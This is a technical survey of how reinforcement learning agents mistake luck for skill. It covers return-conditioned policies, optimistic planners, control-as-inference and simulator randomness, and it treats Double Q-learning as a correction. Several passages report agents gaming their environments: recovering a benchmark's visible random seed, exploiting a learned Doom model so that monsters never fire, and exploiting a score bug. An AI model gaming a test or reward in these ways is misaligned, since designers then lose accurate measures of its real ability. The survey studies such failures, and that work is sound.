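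Suppose an agent chose at random between a sure action, which always returns 5, and a gamble, which returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The gamble is worth 1 on average. A model trained on the log of these choices learns

P(action | return) = P(return | action) × P(action) / P(return)

Only the gamble ever returned 10, so a model asked for a return of 10 always gambles. It gets 1 on average, while the sure action would give it 5. The same model always takes the sure action when asked for a return of 5.

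The model's prediction is correct, since every run that returned 10 began with the gamble. But the designer wants the action with the highest average return, which also depends on the runs where the gamble returned 0. Asking for a return of 10 excludes those runs. The agent behaves as if the gamble always returned 10, so its error resembles a false belief about the odds more than a preference for risk.

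### Requested and achieved returns

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the Decision Transformer on three tasks that involve chance. In the simplest, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other two are gambles. The log contains each action equally often. One gamble gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so it accounts for a third of the runs that returned 1. A policy that imitates those runs averages

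⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

The second task was Connect Four against an opponent that did not play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Part of the log came from a player who always used that column, which can win if the opponent happens not to block it. The third task was a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for making a tile of value 128 and nothing otherwise.

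The researchers varied the requested return and recorded the best average each method achieved. They compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning, which learns action values from a fixed log, and with their own method, ESPER. The highest possible average is 1 in every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
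| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In 2048, the Decision Transformer could not win much more than half its games, even when asked for a return of 1. Increasing its training data from 5% to 100% of a 5-million-step log did not help. The Connect Four result is less certain, because the paper's text gives the Decision Transformer's best average as at most 0.2, not 0.8. ESPER did better whichever number is correct, but the Decision Transformer beat conservative Q-learning only if 0.8 is correct.

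The gambling task is direct evidence of unintended risk-seeking because the agent gave up a guaranteed reward of 1 for gambles that lose on average. In the two games, the agent got less reward than the designer requested, but the results don't show whether it chose riskier moves or just worse ones.

### Removing luck from the request

Paster and colleagues prove that a model that imitates perfectly can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if selecting the runs with that outcome leaves the probabilities of chance events unchanged. In the example with the sure 5, selecting the runs that returned 10 raises the gamble's apparent chance of returning 10 from 10% to 100%, so the model can't reliably achieve a return of 10.

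Their method, ESPER, replaces each run's return with an average that doesn't depend on luck, in three steps:

- A network sorts the runs into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help a second network predict what the environment does next.
- The method calculates the average return of each cluster.
- A policy learns to imitate the actions that went with each average.

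The penalty keeps lucky and unlucky runs in the same cluster. If the clusters separated winning gambles from losing ones, knowing the cluster would help the second network predict how a gamble turned out. In the example, one cluster would contain the sure actions, with an average return of 5, and the other would contain all the gambles, with an average of 1. The highest return in the relabeled data is then 5, and an agent asked for that return takes the sure action.

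Paster and colleagues checked this explanation by training several versions with different settings on the gambling task. The versions whose clusters contained more information about chance events performed worse. The method needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and how the clusters happen to form.

### How high a standard to set

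Imitating success does not always encourage gambling. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that if success is a yes-or-no outcome and the objective is to succeed as often as possible, exact imitation of successful runs never lowers the success rate. For a single choice, the relative improvement is

(standard deviation of success rates across actions / average success rate)²

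If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and appear equally often in the log, imitating the successes raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. The method fails here because it barely changes the policy, not because it makes the policy reckless.

The danger comes from using a threshold to turn a numerical return into success or failure. Russo describes an alternative that preserves the original objective. It rescales returns to between 0 and 1, then labels each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. In the example, a run that returned 5 is labeled a success half the time, and a run that returned 10 always is. The sure action then succeeds 50% of the time and the gamble 10%, so the formula gives an improvement of (0.2/0.3)², or 44%. The table compares this with other ways of choosing which runs to imitate.

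| Runs the model imitates | How often it gambles | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50% | 3 |
| Runs labeled successes with probability return/10 | 17% | 4.33 |
| Runs that returned at least 5 | 9% | 4.64 |
| Runs that returned 10 | 100% | 1 |

A moderate threshold does better here than the random labels because it separates the two actions more sharply. A threshold above 5 makes the agent worse than the random choices in the log. With the random labels, the designer can keep improving the policy by repeating the process with new runs. A second round would reduce gambling to about 4% and raise the average return to 4.85.

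Russo shows the same pattern with 100 options. One has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, with most rewards near 0 or 1. The good option exceeds a threshold of 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical poor one. At a threshold of 0.99, the figures are about 1.5% and 6.4%, so imitation favors the poor, volatile options. It then does only slightly worse than choosing at random, since 99 of the 100 options are equally poor, but it averages about 0.4 less than always choosing the good option.

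### Planning for good luck

Planners can make a similar mistake if they search over actions and chance events together, because they then select the outcome as well as the action, although the agent controls only the action. The Trajectory Transformer, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts whole sequences of states, actions and rewards, searches for a sequence with a high return, and takes the first action in it. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two actions. The first leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal chance, and the second to 6 or 4. The second action is better on average, with a mean reward of 5 instead of 0, but the search chooses the first because it can lead to 10.

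In the first experiment, a simple driving task, the agent's car follows another along a straight road for up to ten seconds. Half the time, the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment before the 70-meter mark, and otherwise it speeds up. The agent cannot tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 if it crashes. The training log came from controllers that ranged from cautious to aggressive, and it included some crashes.

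| Method | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the whole log | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return in the log | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, request tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
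| Villaflor and colleagues' method | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the log | 78.6 | 100% |

When asked for the highest return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. It took far more risk than the other methods and had the lowest average return, making it the clearest case of unintended risk-seeking in a deep network in this report so far. The Trajectory Transformer's aggressive search is harder to judge because it crashed occasionally but still earned more than the default search. A risk-neutral designer would prefer it to the default, but not to the methods that earned more without crashing.

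The tuned request worked well, but Villaflor and colleagues found that its best value was quite arbitrary. In a more complex environment, a designer would struggle to choose that value without first testing the agent there.

Their own method trains one model of the agent's behavior and another of the environment's responses. Each model has a small set of internal codes, which stand for different behaviors in the first model and different futures in the second. The planner predicts the return for up to 256 combinations of behavior and future, then chooses the behavior whose worst predicted return is highest. In the example above, the worst returns are −10 and 4, so it takes the action whose worst return is 4.

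Separating the two models stops the planner from acting as if it could choose chance outcomes, but judging each behavior by its worst future makes the planner risk-averse. It would choose an action that leads to 6 or 4 over one that leads to 20 or 3, because 4 is better than 3, even though the averages are 5 and 11.5.

Results from CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, are mixed. In one test, on dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, the Decision Transformer completed 92% of routes when asked for the highest return in the log and 96% with a tuned request, compared with 95.3% for plain imitation. Villaflor and colleagues suspect that optimism caused the 92% result, but it had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between training runs. In a second test, with lane changes and highway driving, the Decision Transformer asked for the highest return had 1.7 collisions per kilometer,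 compared with 4.6 for imitation and 1.9 for Villaflor and colleagues' method. Requesting the highest return does not always make an agent drive recklessly.

### Treating success as evidence

The same error appears in an approach that treats decision-making as probabilistic inference, which *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives in detail. The approach adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to every step, which marks the step as "optimal" with probability exp(r), where r is the reward. This is a valid probability only if rewards are zero or less, which can be arranged by subtracting a constant from every reward. The algorithm then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent probably took.

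Let B(s, a) be the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal after action a in state s, and let B(s′) be the same probability starting from the next state. Then

B(s, a) = exp(r) × E[B(s′)]

Taking logarithms, with Q = log B(s, a) and V = log B(s′), gives

Q(s, a) = r + log E[exp(V(s′))]

An ordinary risk-neutral update would use the average value of the next state, r + E[V(s′)], leaving out the discount factor. The inferred version gives much more weight to good outcomes. If the reward is 0 and the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal chance, it gives

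log[(e⁰ + e¹⁰)/2] ≈ 9.3

although the average is 5. The gamble that pays 10 one time in ten comes out at about 7.7, so it looks better than the sure 5. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, the inferred policy gambles about 94% of the time.

Levine explains that the method in effect assumes the agent can influence chance events, with a penalty for changing their true probabilities. The following identity shows this:

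log E[exp(V)] = max over q of { average of V under q − D(q, p) }

Here p is the true distribution of outcomes, q is any other distribution over the same outcomes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from p. For the equal chances of 0 and 10, the best q makes 10 almost certain. The average under q is then almost 10, and subtracting the penalty of about 0.7 leaves 9.3. The agent therefore values the bet as if it could choose the odds itself, subject only to that penalty.

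The size of the error depends on a parameter called the temperature, τ. In the form that Rawat gives, the update is

Q(s, a) = r + τ log E[exp(V(s′)/τ)]

For the same bet, a temperature of 10 gives a value of about 6.2, and a temperature of 100 gives about 5.1. When outcomes vary little compared with τ, the second term is close to the mean plus variance/(2τ), the same formula that O'Donoghue uses to encourage exploration. But here the variance comes from random outcomes, so it doesn't shrink as the agent learns.

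Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on choices as dividing τ by 10. A risk-neutral agent would make the same choices after such a change of units, but this agent takes more risk. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) describes a controller that makes a similar adjustment automatically. As its average cost falls, it scales up the cost differences, so it seeks more risk as it improves.

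The standard correction keeps the environment's transition probabilities fixed and lets the inference change only the policy. Levine shows that this gives

Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

where the sum is over actions. The equal chances of 0 and 10 are now worth 5. In the choice between the sure 5 and the gamble worth 1, the policy gambles only about 1.8% of the time. It still does so because the method rewards some randomness in the agent's own actions, and it would choose a sure payment of 1 just as often.

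This correction is called structured variational inference, and *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) uses it for the same reason. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) also applies it and notes that a less restricted form of inference would tilt the inferred transitions toward high-value states. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm whose overestimates Duan and colleagues measured, also optimizes an objective with fixed transition probabilities, so its overestimation has a different cause.

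### Giving the best runs more weight

Training can also favor lucky runs without discarding the others. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022), Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues rank each batch of 30 runs by total reward and weight each run by its rank when updating the policy. In their optimistic setting, a run at the 90th percentile counts about 3.6 times as much as one at the 10th, and their pessimistic setting reverses this weighting.

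The researchers tested both settings in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where robots move among randomly placed obstacles and goals, and subtracted a fixed amount of reward for each safety violation. In the three environments where they compared the weightings in detail, pessimistic agents earned a higher total reward and committed fewer violations than optimistic or equally weighted ones. A moderately pessimistic setting also beat two standard algorithms, including PPO, on both measures in five of six environments, and a less pessimistic one did so in the sixth.

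Agents trained to improve their worst runs had a higher average return, even though they did not maximize that average directly. Markowitz and colleagues attribute the gain partly to exploration. These pessimistic agents kept their actions more varied for longer, which reduced the chance of settling on a poor policy too early. They also kept working on the situations they handled worst, whereas optimistic agents became "myopic" and concentrated on a few situations they already handled well. The results therefore show that favoring the best runs can lower the average return, but not that it does so by making agents choose gambles.

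Optimism about outcomes can be mathematically equivalent to seeking risk. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this for teams of agents in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a log-exp formula like Levine's. The optimism applies to which actions the team will take, while the transition probabilities keep their true values. They introduce it deliberately, because an agent that expects its partners to make mistakes may abandon a good joint plan.

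### When outcomes are not random

None of these methods mistakes luck for skill in a deterministic environment, because a sequence of actions that returned 10 once will return 10 again. When only one next state is possible, log E[exp(V)] in Levine's formula equals V, so the formula reduces to the ordinary update. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual tests for learning from fixed logs, such as simulated robots and Atari games, are mostly deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem. Return-conditioned policies can still fail in deterministic environments when the best route combines parts of several runs and no single run followed it, because the log then contains no example of that route's return for the model to imitate.

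When a language model picks its next word or part of a word, the new state is always the old text with that piece added, so the transition is deterministic. Russo shows that, as a result, fine-tuning on successful answers creates no mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the new policy will reach. This would not hold for a model that also calls outside tools with unpredictable results.

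Whether an outcome counts as luck also depends on what the agent can observe. Even if the leading car in Villaflor and colleagues' task followed a fixed plan, the agent could not see that plan, so a safe run at high speed was still lucky. An agent that can predict a simulator's random events may reliably succeed when it takes risks there, then fail when it takes the same risks in an environment where it cannot predict them.

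## How agents exploit the randomness of a simulator

Training in a simulator can teach an agent to take risks that are harmless only in the simulator. A simulator usually generates random events from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same events. Suppose a simulated robot can take a path worth 8, or a ledge worth 10 if no gust of wind hits it and 0 otherwise. If training always uses the same seed, and that seed produces no gust during the crossing, the ledge returns 10 every time and the robot learns to choose it. When the gusts vary and hit the robot on 30% of crossings, the ledge returns only 7 on average, which is less than the robot would get from the path.

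An agent can also fail outside its simulator without gambling. If the robot had memorized a fixed series of movements for the safe path, a slippery patch could make it fail there too. Lower returns under new conditions show that a policy is brittle. Showing that training made the agent take more risk also requires evidence that it passed over a safer option with a higher average return under fresh random draws.

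### Randomness the agent can predict

Atari games in the original Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used platform for training agents, are an extreme case because almost every game starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the Brute, an algorithm that exploits this. It records the sequences of actions it has tried and the rewards that followed. One try of each sequence is enough, because the result never varies. The Brute repeats the best sequence found so far, with occasional random actions to search for a better one.

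The researchers then introduced "sticky actions". At every step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. They trained each algorithm for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
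|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute beat DQN in two of the five games. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell by between 62% and 100%, while DQN's changed by at most 11%. The Brute replays a memorized sequence of actions, which depends on exact timing. Each switch to a new action has a 25% chance of being late, so ten switches all happen on time only 5.6% of the time. DQN responds to what is on the screen, so it can adjust after a delay.

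These results show that a high score in a deterministic game may require no ability to react. They don't show how well a plan learned in a deterministic game works in a noisy one, because the Brute also trained with the noise. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone (2015) that comes closer to testing this. An agent that memorized its actions did much worse under mild noise. A version trained with noise scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with disturbances. Both experiments measured how brittle the agents were, but neither measured whether they had chosen more dangerous routes.

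Randomizing only the start of a game prevents memorization less effectively than adding noise throughout. If the game begins with a random wait of up to 30 steps, there are only 31 possible starts, and an agent can memorize a sequence of actions for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well with random starts.

The type of noise also affects what the agent learns. In the game Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, replacing the chosen action with a random one can throw the player off the edge. An agent trained this way would have reason to avoid edges that are safe in the normal game. With sticky actions, the agent can reduce this risk by stopping before it reaches the edge. Injected noise prepares an agent only for disturbances similar to those the designer added, and too much noise can make the agent too cautious.

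Average scores can also hide failures in agents that don't rely on memorized sequences. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) ran agents trained with five algorithms from every variation of a game's start and checked 43 safety properties, such as whether the player's gun never overheats in the game Assault. All five agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for all five. A single bad run counts as a violation, so a risk-neutral agent could violate some properties and still maximize its average score, which means the test reveals brittleness but doesn't show that the agents take excessive risks.

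Giacobbe and colleagues reduced the violations with a shield that runs the emulator ahead of the game and blocks actions that could soon lead to an unsafe state. Looking three steps ahead fixed all the violations they considered simple. But the shield needs an exact emulator of the agent's environment, which a robot in the real world doesn't have.

An agent that can predict random events may appear to handle risk very well. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a bandit task with a visible random seed, which an agent recovered and used to choose the best option in every round. They built this test to study how severe such a flaw can be, and it does not estimate how often agents exploit one.

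In the first section's choice between a sure 0 and a bet with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, an agent that knew each result in advance would take only winning bets, about 46% of all rounds, and earn about 0.35 per round. If it bet equally often on draws it couldn't predict, it would lose about 0.05 per round. Shao and colleagues recommend hiding or varying the settings of the random number generator. Testing on fresh seeds reveals this exploit only if the agent cannot recover those seeds too.

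### Exploring without noise, then training with it

Deterministic training can still be useful if the agent later learns to handle noise. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) used this approach for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards that require long, precise sequences of actions. In the first phase, the algorithm saves states of the deterministic game, returns to a promising one and takes random actions from there. It keeps the highest-scoring route to each type of state.

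The second phase trains a neural network under random starts and sticky actions, using the saved routes as demonstrations. The network first practices the end of a route, then starts from earlier points as it improves. It learns with PPO to score highly despite the randomness and doesn't have to copy the route exactly, so in principle it can abandon a shortcut that works only with perfect timing.

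This phase succeeded in 40% of attempts with one demonstration and in all five attempts with ten demonstrations. The final networks averaged 43,763 points and completed the first level in 99.8% of noisy tests. The routes from the first phase averaged 57,439 points, but many of them exploited a bug that gave unlimited points. The researchers excluded those routes from the second phase, so the difference between the averages doesn't measure how much the noise lowered scores.

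*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) compares the two phases on eleven games. After training with noise, the networks scored higher than the deterministic routes in seven games, the same in one and lower in three. In Gravitar, the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588. Some routes may have depended on exact timing, but imperfect training could also explain the drop.

The method requires a route that practice can make reliable. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in poker, no sequence of actions guarantees two aces. If the shuffle were fixed, the agent could save a plan in the first phase that bets everything just before the aces arrive, but practice would not make that plan work reliably with fresh shuffles. The 2021 paper also presents a version that uses a trained policy to return to saved states, so the agent can handle randomness from the start.

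### Too few scenarios

An agent can benefit from a simulator's randomness without predicting individual events. If the designer compares policies on the same few seeds, training can select a gamble that happens to win on them. Suppose a bet pays 1 with 40% probability and loses 1 otherwise, so it loses 0.2 on average. On five fixed seeds, it has about a 32% chance of winning at least three times and looking profitable. If 20 policies each make a different, independent bet like this, at least one will almost certainly look profitable.

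| Number of seeds | Chance that one bet looks profitable | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 15% | 96% |
| 101 | 2% | 34% |
| 401 | less than 0.01% | less than 0.1% |

A policy that always takes a guaranteed reward of 0 scores 0 on every seed, so luck cannot improve its score. Choosing the policy with the highest average score therefore favors gambles over safe policies when there are few seeds. This is the optimizer's curse applied to a choice between whole policies.

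Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this error simulation optimization bias. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of policy θ in scenario ξ, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average over n randomly drawn scenarios. The inequality for noisy action values then also holds for policies:

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max E[J(θ, ξ)]

where both maximums are over policies. The bias is the average amount by which the best score on the sampled scenarios exceeds the best average return any policy can achieve over all scenarios. For a choice between the sure 0 and one such bet, it is 0.4 with one scenario and about 0.10 with five. With five scenarios, training therefore promises 0.10 on average, while the chosen policy actually loses about 0.06.

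Muratore and colleagues also prove that adding scenarios never increases this bias. A policy's average score over six scenarios equals the mean of six averages over five scenarios, each leaving out a different one. A single policy cannot do better across those six averages than policies chosen separately for each. The expected best score with six scenarios is therefore at most the expected best score with five.

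The researchers illustrate this with a person in a catapult who doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus. The person sets the spring to make the expected flight as low as possible. When the researchers chose the setting using 30 random draws of the planet, the simulated height was about 0.9 meters lower on average than the best achievable. This bias shrank steadily as they added draws.

Their algorithm uses this idea to decide when to stop training. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulated conditions, then trains several reference policies on other sets. It measures how far the candidate falls short of each reference policy under the conditions the reference policy trained on. If the estimated shortfall could plausibly exceed a chosen limit, the algorithm starts another round with more conditions. The method takes a lot of computing because most of the training goes into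 policies that the designer will never deploy.

The researchers tested the resulting policies on two real devices, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. They ran 40 trials per policy with the ball and 10 with the pole. Policies trained in a single version of the simulator failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole, although they had solved both tasks in simulation. Most policies trained in simulators with varied physical properties, such as mass and friction, worked on the real devices without further training.

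This is strong evidence that training on a single model makes policies brittle. Muratore and colleagues suggest that a wrong friction value might explain the failures with the ball. They did not give the agent a choice between a safe option and a gamble, so the experiment can't show that the agent became more willing to take risks.

Varying the simulator helps only with conditions that the variation covers. The stopping rule assumes that the real system lies within the simulated range, which designers cannot guarantee. Muratore and colleagues suspect that wear on a plastic gear, which their simulator left out, made all the policies perform worse in the pole task.

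*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves more generally that if the set of simulators is finite or satisfies a smoothness condition, the best policy for a random simulator from that set loses little in the real environment. The loss grows more slowly than the length of the task, so it approaches zero per step in long tasks. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) adjusts the range of simulated conditions using returns from the real system. This relies less on the designer's guesses, but it requires real trials, which could cause harm if the policy is dangerous.

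A designer can detect a lucky gamble by testing the agent on held-out scenarios, which are not used in training. But with only five held-out seeds, the losing bet would still look profitable 32% of the time, so the test needs many scenarios. The test becomes less reliable if the designer tries many policies on the same held-out scenarios and picks the best. To address this, Ecoffet and colleagues tested between 10 and 50 saved networks from each run, re-tested the highest-scoring one, and reported only its second score.

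### Learned simulators that leave out bad outcomes

More random seeds don't help if the simulator leaves out the danger. This can happen when a neural network learns to imitate the environment and the agent then trains inside that imitation. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built such a simulator for a task based on the video game Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

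They recorded 10,000 runs of a player that moved at random. One network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game. The controller chose its actions based on the compressed image and the prediction network's internal state.

The prediction network gives a range of possible next frames, and a setting τ controls how randomly the simulator picks among them. Usually, the simulator raises the probability of each type of outcome to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing, that chance falls to about 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and to less than one in a billion at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1.30 it rises to about 16%. A low setting can therefore remove an occasional danger that the network has learned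 to predict.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five settings and tested it in both games. The table gives average scores and standard deviations, with 100 runs of the real game for each controller. A player that moved at random survived for 210 ± 108 steps in the real game.

| Randomness setting τ | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
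| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At τ = 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. The controller therefore got a nearly perfect score in the learned game without learning to dodge, and it did slightly worse than random movement in the real one. In early experiments, controllers also found movements that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites this as an example of an agent exploiting a flaw in the learned model to win.

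More randomness made such flaws harder to exploit. At τ = 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller trained in it had the highest average score in the real game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a conference version of the same work, reports that agents that do well at higher values of τ generally do better in the real game.

Raising τ from 1.15 to 1.30 reduced average survival by 339 steps and cut the standard deviation from 556 to 139. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the result as a less risky strategy. If the goal is only to maximize average survival, the controller from τ = 1.15 is better, and the extra noise made the agent too cautious. Scores in the learned game kept falling as τ rose, so finding the best setting also required tests in the real game.

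The results at low settings of τ are clear evidence of brittleness but weaker evidence of risk-seeking. The controllers from τ = 0.10 and τ = 0.50 had low average scores, but their scores also varied little because they usually died early. Unintended risk-seeking would produce both a lower average and a wider spread of real scores, and no setting clearly showed both when compared with another. The controllers did arguably take a risk by ignoring fireballs, which was safe in the learned game.

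A common remedy for flaws in the model is to repeatedly have the agent play the real game, retrain the model on the new data, and train the agent in the improved model. If the agent ignores fireballs, its early deaths in the real game provide examples of the danger that was missing from the model. Ha and Schmidhuber propose this for harder tasks but found one round sufficient for theirs. The method works less well when the missing outcome is rare or too harmful to allow.

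Other methods use an ensemble, a set of models trained separately. Muratore and colleagues mention one from 2018, by Kurutach and colleagues, that repeatedly fits several models to real data and trains the policy on samples from a randomly chosen model. Suppose monsters never fire in one of five models. A policy that ignores fireballs might survive for 2,100 steps in that model and 200 in each of the others, an average of 580. A policy that dodges fireballs and survives for 900 steps in every model would do better, so training would favor it.

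Some methods train the policy mainly on its worst cases. In simulated tests by Muratore and colleagues, one such method did better under difficult conditions, such as low friction, but worse under normal ones. This trade-off makes sense for a designer who wants to avoid bad outcomes, but the training objective is no longer risk-neutral.

Ensembles also fail when all the models leave out the same danger. One in 1,000 crossings of the earlier ledge ends in a fall, so a log of 1,000 crossings has about a 37% chance of containing no falls. Every model trained on a log without falls could predict that the ledge is safe.

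## Double estimators, which choose with one estimate and score with another

Q-learning uses the same noisy estimate to pick the best action and to value it, which causes maximization bias. A double estimator picks the action with one estimate and values it with another, so a lucky result from a gamble no longer automatically inflates the value of the state where the gamble is available. This can cause the opposite error, an underestimate that tends to grow with noise, and an agent that used to gamble may then become too cautious.

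### Double Q-learning, line by line

Van Hasselt's algorithm keeps two tables of action values, A and B. At each step, it does the following:

1. It chooses an action using both tables. In the experiments, the agent averaged the two values for each action and explored with ε-greedy.
2. It observes the reward r and the new state s′.
3. It picks one of the tables at random to update.
4. If it picks A, it finds a\*, the action with the highest value in s′ according to A.
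5. It looks up the value of a\* in table B and uses that value in the target for A:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a\*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

If the algorithm picks B instead, the tables swap roles.

Each result goes into only one table. Suppose a single-number bet in roulette wins on its first try and the win is recorded in table A. The bet's value in A is now $35, so later updates to A select that bet but use its value from B, which is still $0 if B has no results for it. The win therefore does not raise A's targets.

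The agent still learns from all its data because both tables guide its actions. Keeping two tables takes twice the memory, and each table gets half as many updates. Van Hasselt proves that both tables converge to the correct values under conditions much like those for Q-learning.

### Why the score cannot be too high on average

Let μᵢ be the true value of action i, and let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be two independent, unbiased estimates of it. If a\* is the action with the highest estimate in A, then

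E[B at a\*] = Σ P(a\* = i) × μᵢ ≤ max μᵢ

The first step holds because the error in Bᵢ is independent of whether A ranked action i highest, so Bᵢ still averages μᵢ when A chooses i. The expected score is therefore a weighted average of the true values, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

The two sides are equal only if A always selects one of the best actions. The double estimator therefore underestimates whenever A is noisy enough to sometimes select an inferior action. If all the actions are equally good, A cannot select an inferior one, so the estimate is right on average.

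For example, an agent can choose between a sure 0 and a bet worth −1. Each table's estimate of the bet is either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal chance, so it is either +1 or −3. Declining the bet is best, so the choice is worth 0.

| A's estimate of the bet | B's estimate of the bet | Value if A selects and scores | Value if A selects and B scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
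| −3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

On average, an agent using the single estimator would give up to 0.5 in reward to reach this choice, while one using the double estimator would give up to 0.5 to avoid it.

The proof covers one decision with fixed data. In Double Q-learning, each table's updates use values from the other, and the agent uses both tables to choose which actions to try, so the tables are not fully independent.

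The correction also changes only the value passed back to earlier states, so it doesn't help an agent whose only decision is whether to take a single bet. When the agent acts, it still takes the option with the highest average across the two tables. Suppose it has tried a bet with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1 a hundred times, with 50 results in each table. The average of the two tables equals the average of all 100 results, so about 16% of agents still prefer the bet to a sure 0.

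### How the correction responds to noise

The eight losing bets in Sutton and Barto's example all have the same expected reward of −0.1, so the double estimator's estimate for the state that offers them averages −0.1, however noisy the rewards are. The estimate from the ordinary maximum rises as the noise grows.

An individual agent can still be wrong. If each bet's payoff has a standard deviation of 1, and an agent has tried each bet 24 times and split the results equally between the tables, its double estimate is above zero about 36% of the time, compared with about 95% for the ordinary maximum.

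A double estimator splits the data between two tables, so each table's errors are √2 times as large as those of a single table trained on all the data. When actions differ in value, this extra noise makes the double estimator select the wrong one more often. For example, if one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, with normally distributed errors, it selects the action worth 0 more often than a single table would.

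| Standard deviation of the error with all data in one table | Single estimator | Double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 0.60 |

The state is worth 1 in both rows. An agent with the single estimator would give up as much as 0.67 to reach the noisier version instead of the quieter one, while one with the double estimator would give up as much as 0.24 to avoid it. Double estimation can therefore replace an attraction to noise with a smaller aversion to it. Waltz and Okhrin cite a conjectured limit on the underestimate, and that limit also grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the results.

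Waltz and Okhrin cite statistical work from 1968 onward showing that, for various distributions, no unbiased estimator of the highest expected value exists.

### Better choices without accurate values

Van Hasselt's grid world shows that an agent can choose much better while its value estimates remain poor. As described earlier, each step before the goal gives −12 or +10 with equal chance, and the final action gives 5. The goal is four moves from the start, so the best policy takes five actions and averages +0.2 per step. With the discount factor of 0.95, the starting state is worth

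5γ⁴ − (1 + γ + γ² + γ³) ≈ 0.36

Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than Q-learning over 10,000 learning steps, averaged across 10,000 experiments, but its estimate for the starting state did not get much closer to 0.36.

An agent's choices depend on how its estimates rank the actions. Suppose finishing is worth 2 and wandering is worth 1. An agent that estimates these values as 1 and 0 underestimates both by 1 but still chooses to finish. If it instead estimates them as 2 and 2.1, its average error is smaller, but it chooses to wander.

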